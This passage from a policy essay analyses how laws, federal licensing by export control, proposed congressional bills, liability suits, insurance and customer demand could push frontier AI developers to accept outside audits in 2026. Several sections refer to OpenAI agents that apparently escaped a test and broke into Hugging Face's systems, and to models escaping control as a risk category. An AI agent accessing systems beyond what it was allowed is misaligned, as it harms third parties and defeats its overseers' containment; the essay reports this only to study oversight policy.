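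So far, enforcement in California has mostly exposed weaknesses in the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No state lawsuit over the release seems to have been reported. California then decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below its reporting threshold. According to Gluck, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death, injury or loss of property. A law meant to gather early evidence would work better if it also counted near misses.

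New York's RAISE Act hasn't taken effect. It sets a much shorter deadline for incident reports than California's law, and its regulator can write detailed rules without new legislation. That rulemaking power could help the state keep up with the technology, but it also gives companies a regulator to lobby.

### How audits dropped out and came back

California and New York both first considered much stricter laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits and fined a company up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation. For a model that cost $500 million in compute, the maximum fine would have been $50 million, 50 times what SB 53 allows. According to National Law Review, an early version of New York's law also required third-party audits and set penalties of up to $30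 million. The governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law doesn't require audits.

Illinois's SB 315 largely copies the other two states' laws but restores independent audits, which large developers must have every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. All three states allow a company to comply through an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

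One state's law can have effects well beyond its borders. A developer is unlikely to build separate models for Illinois and Ohio, so an audit required in Illinois would probably examine the same model and safety work that customers everywhere rely on. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws together a de facto national standard.

California has also moved towards outside verification. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Governor Newsom signed two more bills. One has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, with a date of 1 January 2028, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. If these measures work as planned, the states will have gone in about three years from requiring developers to share information to requiring them to let outsiders help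 judge the risks. None of these laws makes a developer wait for an outsider's permission to release a model.

### Permission without published rules

The federal government came closer to requiring permission, and did so without a new law. The June executive order on early government access to models set up only voluntary reviews, as Roll Call reports, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

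On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

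Export controls are an awkward tool for this. They let the government require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to sensitive technology. An AI company with millions of users can't easily tell which of them are foreign, so a restriction on foreign access can become a restriction on everyone. Export law was also not designed for deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough for the public at home, which a safety regulator has to decide.

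Still, the approach was effective at getting access, because a developer that has just seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days will not treat the next request for early testing as optional. It was also faster than legislation. Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview only in April, and Congress could hardly have passed a law by June.

The weakness is that companies don't know what they have to do to pass. In July OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, complained about an "undefined federal process" and said that models were being tested before the government had finished the testing framework. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, expected the framework by early August. In November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials still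 would not disclose information about it.

This uncertainty gives a developer a reason to keep quiet in public. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost it $500 million, and a frank public report on its model's hacking abilities would raise the chance of one from 5% to 15%. Publishing the report would then cost $50 million on average. The company would do better to brief officials privately and publish something bland. The government would learn about the danger, but other developers, outside researchers and the public would not. Private dealings also make it hard to tell whether officials are treating a company harshly because its model is dangerous or because they dislike its politics.

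Published rules would reduce the problem. The government could state which abilities justify a delay, how long it has to decide and where a company can appeal. It could also promise not to punish a company merely for publishing bad news. Developers might then aim to score just below a published limit, but officials could keep the exact test questions secret.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress began 2026 much less willing to pass binding rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought it was harmful overall because it would block so many state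 laws.

Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up the safety provisions, and Trahan has since revised it. By early December, two stronger bills were competing with it, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

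| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, whose approval every advanced model would need | The government, if a model is dangerous |
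| Safety standards | Set by the government | Enforced through licences | No binding federal standards |

SAFE would take the most authority away from developers. Government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. This fits the finding that many important decisions come before launch. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a developer's models improved, or what went into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A legal limit would also avoid the antitrust problem of developers agreeing among themselves to slow down.

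But most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months. The events from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the White House's December timetable for auditors took about eight months. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so until the rest took effect, the government could halt a model but would have no routine way to learn when it should. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for MONITOR. Under the July text of FRONTIER, the regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules, and large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor within a year.

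The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles some problems better than the state laws do. It counts losing control of a model as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. It also defines a "large" developer by spending as well as revenue. A developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years but needs only $50 million in revenue, so the bill would cover a well-funded newcomer long before it reached the states' threshold of $500 million in revenue.

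The July text was weaker in other respects. The regulator could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, although Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less. The Commerce Secretary would also choose the new regulator without Senate confirmation, a gap that the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* attributes largely to a quirk of naming.

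Many advocates want rules closer to SAFE's. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter also asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones (ARI, 2026). Jacobs called her bill "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

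SAFE is still a discussion draft, and MONITOR was introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then have a majority, but they will need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Private verifiers or government testers

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Under the July text of FRONTIER, an organisation applying for a licence would submit its tests and methods for approval and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

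This last rule addresses the weakness of credit rating agencies. A verifier that approved a dangerous model to please a client could lose its whole business. Verifiers also have a strong reason to put criticism in writing.

One argument for private verifiers is flexibility. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say when a developer has tested a model enough, so the science has to develop quickly. Several organisations trying different methods might improve it faster than one agency.

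But several verifiers make more sense in an industry with hundreds of companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers. It says government testing could therefore be faster and more independent than building a private verification industry from nothing. It adds that any requirement to pass an assessment would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

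A more basic problem with the July text is that it defines protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and a certain $20 billion in benefits would pass, because its expected damage is $10 billion. Many people would not accept that gamble on their behalf, even with an honest verifier. Whether the government or a private body runs the tests matters less than who decides how much danger is acceptable, and elected lawmakers have the best claim to decide that.

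### What developers ask for and what they lobby for

OpenAI says it wants regulation. In July Lehane wrote that governments, not only developers, should make critical decisions about frontier safety. He wanted the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced models, and he supported requirements for companies on audits, incident reports, security and whistleblower protection. He wanted states to pass matching laws until Congress acts, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In September OpenAI urged congressional offices to act, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that it endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party reviews.

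A developer can have several reasons to ask for a law. It may believe the risks are serious and need its rivals bound by the same rules so that it can be more cautious without falling behind. A single national rule is also cheaper to follow than many state ones. After the events of June, a company would prefer a written procedure to an unexpected order from the Commerce Department, and supporting a moderate law now may prevent a harsher one after the next accident. Because these motives are compatible, a sincere company and a cynical one could ask Congress for the same law.

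OpenAI's record is therefore more informative than its statements. According to CSIS, the company openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The same year, *Time* reported that it had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from Washington. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government from state AI laws. If both efforts had succeeded, developers would not have been bound by California's strict rules or by any federal ones. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

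OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. The group targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, among others. The donations are Brockman's, not OpenAI's, but they may still discourage legislators from proposing strict AI bills.

Even so, OpenAI's position seems to have changed. It now praises Illinois for requiring audits, as SB 1047 would have done two years earlier. Lehane still warns states against "policy creep" and wants them to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts. This division of labour is reasonable only if the federal reviews exist, because otherwise developers could use it to avoid scrutiny.

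Anthropic has usually been friendlier to regulation. It endorsed SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. But in October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws.

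*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic replied that the bill reflected proposals it had advocated openly since June. The draft has useful parts, such as requiring evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But it is hard to show that a danger is "imminent" when a model's worst abilities may appear only after release. Amodei had also earlier wanted a federal agency that could block releases, and the June withdrawal gave Anthropic a commercial reason to want that power narrowed.

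The most useful sign that a company is sincere is its support for a specific bill that would require it to give something up. OpenAI's endorsement of mandatory reviews partly meets that standard, but support for government examiners with the power to stop a training run would meet it more fully.

### When governments pull the other way

Governments have also discouraged safety rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. California's SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as it passed, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG considered it unclear whether the California, New York and Illinois laws would face such a challenge. A developer deciding how much to invest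 in compliance has to consider that a law may not last.

The federal government has also pressed a developer to drop its own limits. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

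The dispute gives developers a fair argument against giving one government all authority over their models. An official who can block a dangerous model could also punish a company for being too careful. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the regulator require more caution but never less, and letting companies challenge its orders in court. But if a company uses this argument to reject all outside authority, it is asking the public to trust its chief executive instead.

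### Promises between countries

International agreements could reassure developers that foreign rivals will be careful too, but the ones made in late 2026 contain few firm duties.

- The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, has the support of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
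- The Dumfries House Principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles, including that people should always stay in control of AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, found it unclear whether they bind anyone.
- The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, according to Axios. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

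The incident channel may be the most useful of these promises, even though nobody can enforce it. Each country gains if the other quickly contains an escaped AI system, and a warning needn't reveal how either side trains its models. An agreement to slow down would be far harder to reach, because each government would need to see inside the other's data centres to check compliance.

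## Liability, insurance and customers

Even without a new regulator, a developer might accept outside checks if they saved it money. People harmed by a model could sue the developer, insurers could charge less to cover a model that outsiders had examined, and customers could refuse to buy an uncertified one.

### A company can lose only what it has

A company that expects to pay damages for every accident it causes will normally take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This incentive fails when the harm is larger than the company can pay, because the company loses nothing more once it is bankrupt. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

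Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer is worth $1 trillion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its models cause $5 trillion of damage. A precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%.

- Society's expected loss falls by 0.5% of $5 trillion, or $25 billion a year.
- The company's expected loss falls by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year.

If the precaution costs $10 billion a year, it is a bargain for society, but it would save the company only $5 billion. A company that cared only about money would not take the precaution.

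Damages from a real accident could be as large. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Victims would also collect far less than the company's market value, because its shares would collapse after the accident. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's reading, and expected to raise about $117 billion more by selling shares. Together, these sums would cover about 5% of $5 trillion in damages.

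Liability works better for smaller accidents. If the damage were $2 billion, halving the same 1% risk would be worth $10 million a year to society. It would be worth as much to the company if victims always won in court, but only $2.5 million a year if they won a quarter of the time.

The risk of lawsuits can also encourage a developer to hire an auditor if it expects to pass, or discourage it if it expects to fail. In an ordinary negligence case, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. A good audit helps to show that it took care, but a critical one can be used as evidence against it, as can a rival's written warning.

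### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes shared residual liability to deal with judgment-proof developers. If one frontier company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its compute, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from American state insurance guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers pay the claims of one that has failed.

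Suppose the developer in the example has four rivals, each also worth $1 trillion. Together, the five companies can pay the whole $5 trillion. The developer still gains only $5 billion from the precaution, because it loses everything before anyone else pays. But each rival gains $5 billion too. If each of the five contributes $2 billion, they can pay for the precaution and each come out $3 billion ahead.

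The rivals would want proof that the developer had taken the precaution, so they would have a reason to demand audits. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for keeping models under control. The companies might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and charge careless members more.

American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which would raise roughly $16 billion. But operators didn't start inspecting one another's plants until 1979, four years after Congress introduced the shared payments. The payments were only $5 million per reactor then, so this is a weak test of the idea, but it suggests that small shared payments don't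 produce much monitoring by themselves.

One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. But he adds that letting a developer fail might be a mistake if it was close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less careful company would hire its staff. Rivals could then pay earlier and treat the money as a loan. I worry more about the politics of this exception than the economics, because every large developer would claim to be indispensable.

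Friedman also concedes that the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable. If courts rarely do, developers have little reason to worry about paying for harm a rival caused.

Another problem is that, in the example, one accident bankrupts all five companies, including any that had been careful. A government might well refuse to let that happen, and companies that expected a rescue would have less reason to monitor one another. Compute and revenue also measure a company's size better than its carefulness, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Including audit results in the formula would help and would give every developer a direct financial reason to be audited.

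Shared liability would also give established companies a reason to keep newcomers out, since they would be paying for the newcomers' mistakes. Friedman suggests adding an explicit antitrust exemption to the law, which would make it easier to exclude newcomers. Companies like Cohere would need protection, such as an independent body to choose the auditors and set the contributions. An American court would also have difficulty collecting from a developer in China.

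### The suit over Hugging Face

In the best-known lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is suing OpenAI but not asking for damages. LASST filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. It appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue AI, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Duball calls it a class action, but other accounts describe a suit by LASST itself.

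LASST's argument has three steps.

1. California's anti-hacking law forbids anyone to knowingly access a computer system without permission, or to cause such access. LASST says OpenAI did this through its agents.
2. Under AB 316, a California law in force since January, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".
3. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices that injure them. LASST says its staff had to divert dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the breach.

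The first step may be the hardest. AB 316 removes one defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI can say that it never meant its agents to leave the test. AB 316 also might not apply. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it covers AI "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. But California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it had to divert staff time to respond to an unlawful practice, so LASST's claim of injury isn't far-fetched.

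OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". No ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

If LASST wins, the court could order OpenAI not to knowingly access other people's systems without authorisation, including through its agents. Hacking is already illegal, but breaking the order could also bring penalties for contempt. This would give OpenAI a stronger reason to contain its agents, though it could still decide how to do so without any outside check.

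Hugging Face could have claimed damages but hadn't sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for this. Liability can't do much to change a developer's behaviour if the company with the strongest claim doesn't sue.

Florida has asked for something closer to distributed safety. In September its attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. In November four non-profits went further and asked a California court to freeze the development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the next day, the court had not ruled and no defendant had responded.

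The November suit could make developers less candid. Company lawyers will notice that Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings by Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, and on Anthropic's statement to investors about uninsurable harm. Listed companies have to tell investors about serious risks anyway, but chief executives don't have to write frank essays.

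Many of the other claims against OpenAI concern more familiar harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight state attorneys general. Many of their claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media. Cases with identifiable victims are easier to win than cases about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. These suits are therefore more likely to persuade a developer to let outsiders check how its chatbot responds to children than to let them check how the developer contains its agents.

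### How insurance could pay for an audit

Insurers have long made inspection a condition of cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, when boilers often exploded, inspected the boilers it insured. Factory owners let its engineers in because they wanted the insurance.

An AI insurer could do the same. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover and has a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer must charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If an audit and the resulting repairs cut the chance to 1%, the break-even price falls to $10 million. If the audit and repairs cost $4 million a year, the developer saves $6 million a year by accepting them.

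Something similar happened with cyberattacks. After a wave of expensive ransomware claims around 2020, many insurers began requiring customers to protect their accounts with more than a password. They knew what to require because they had seen the same weakness lead to repeated claims.

A catastrophe caused by AI would be much harder to price because there are no past claims. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%, the break-even yearly premium is $500 million by the first estimate and $50 billion by the second. An audit might lower the risk, but the insurer couldn't say by how much. Developers also replace their models so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's risk.

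Many losses could also happen at once. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses don't burn on the same day, but thousands of businesses may depend on the same model. In November 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of about $400 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses caused by a single AI mistake.

No insurer has $5 trillion either. Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $735 billion of capital in mid-2025. That would cover less than 15% of the damage in the example, and reinsurers also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)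 adds that insurers might lack the expertise.

Even a well-informed insurer would care only about the damage its policy covers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. An insurer with a $300 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident costs $300 million or $5 trillion. Halving a 1% annual risk of such an accident would save it $1.5 million a year on average. That might justify paying for an inspection, but it would not justify paying for a $10 billion precaution.

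### What insurers have done so far

Many insurers have declined to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses hadn't checked their cover. Other insurers' policies didn't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market was split and that this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

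Excluding AI from an insurance policy does little by itself to make AI safer, because the insurer then has no reason to inspect it. But the exclusion leaves the business to bear any loss, so the business may ask more questions before it buys a model.

A few companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out if a model performs much worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents, and has advertised cover of up to $50 million. Customers first have their agents tested against the standard, so the insurance pays for an outside check, as boiler insurance did.

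Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen, and insure the remaining risk. An auditor who visits once a year can miss an agent that misbehaves between visits, but an insurer connected to the agent's controls might stop it. Harbor had raised only $10 million, far less than the losses a large company's agents could cause.

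These products are mainly for businesses that build or use AI agents, so they put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic only indirectly, for instance if agents built on Claude become cheaper to insure than agents built on GPT. A lower premium might sway a bank choosing between two models of similar quality, and a developer that kept losing such customers would want to know what problems the insurers' testers had found.

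Governments could also help insurers cover larger losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share very large losses with them. It could offer similar support for AI and require developers to accept outside audits in return. Without that condition, taxpayers would take over part of the risk and developers would have less reason to reduce it.

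### What customers can see

Customers already make many software companies pay for outside audits. Before a business entrusts its data to a supplier, it often asks for a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's assessment of the supplier's security and related controls. No general law requires these reports, but suppliers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, get them because they would lose sales otherwise.

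Demand is strong for this sort of check because a data leak hurts the customer. The more dangerous problems mostly hurt other people.

| Problem | Can the customer notice it? | Who bears most of the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or breakdowns | Usually, and often quickly | The customer |
| Leaked business data | Often, but perhaps months later | The customer and its clients |
| An agent hacks a stranger's system | Rarely | The stranger |
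| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Almost never | The public |

The precaution in the first example was worth $25 billion a year to the world. If the harm would fall equally on 8 billion people, a hospital's 8,000 staff and patients would bear a millionth of it, so the precaution would be worth about $25,000 a year to them. Paying even that much extra for a safer model would make sense only if the hospital's purchase decided whether the developer took the precaution, which is very unlikely.

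Customers also ask for protection against their own losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are unlimited promises to cover someone else's losses. AI companies commonly indemnify business customers against copyright lawsuits. Copyright claims are a serious expense, and Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its own $1.5 billion settlement. But a customer with an indemnity has less reason to investigate the model, since the developer will pay if something goes wrong.

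### Do buyers reward safety?

There is little direct evidence that customers choose models for their lower risk of causing a catastrophe. The American government, which would have to deal with one, has sent mixed signals about whether it considers this risk when buying. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Within a week, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

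The government was harder on Anthropic for refusing some military uses of Claude. Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but that a divided appeals court upheld the department's "supply-chain risk" label in September, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Other developers might conclude that the government, their largest potential customer, will punish them for restricting how their models are used.

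Ordinary users reacted differently. When OpenAI signed its own deal with the department in February 2026, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from one day to the next. This is good evidence that consumers sometimes reward a company for setting limits. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons and had been in the news for days, whereas an unmonitored training run does not attract that kind of attention.

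Businesses are slower to switch. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of respondents had switched AI suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Even a serious accident may not drive customers away. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. A few months later, CrowdStrike reported that it was retaining 97% of its subscription business. Its customers had suffered directly and knew whom to blame, neither of which would be true of most customers after an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

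Anthropic itself seems to expect customers to dislike caution. According to EconoTimes, it warned investors that delaying or restricting a model for more safety testing could harm its competitive position and its customer relationships. A two-month delay disrupts a bank that has planned a product around the new model, and the bank doesn't see the disaster that the delay prevented.

Fear of losing access to a model could make customers care more about whether outsiders have checked it, even if they aren't concerned about biological weapons. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, and businesses that relied on them had to manage without them for 19 days.

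Government agencies could require an outside audit of catastrophic risks in their contracts with AI developers. A government is more likely than a hospital to require one because it answers for the whole public's losses. Cloud companies that sell to American federal agencies often need an independent security assessment under the FedRAMP programme, and many accept this because the contracts are valuable. Agencies can also set terms for a model's behaviour. In July 2025 Trump ordered them to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

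### Which checks these pressures can buy

Customers and insurers are most useful for getting developers to let others judge reliability and data security, since they lose money when those fail and already pay for certificates and tests. Insurers could also run checks themselves, as Harbor hopes to do, because a policy covering thousands of active agents is less risky to sell if someone is monitoring them.

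Ordinary liability is better suited to accidents that hurt outsiders but whose damages a developer can afford, such as an agent damaging another company's systems. It gives developers a reason to let someone test their containment, although they may keep the results private for fear of creating evidence against themselves. For a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay, only shared residual liability, under which other developers cover what the responsible one cannot, would give rivals a strong financial reason to share safety tools and insist on auditing one another. No country appears to have adopted it for AI.

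None of these pressures readily transfers authority away from the developer. An insurer can cancel a policy and a customer can leave, but the developer can keep running the model without them. A court can order the developer to stop, though judges usually wait for evidence of harm, which would come too late in a catastrophe.
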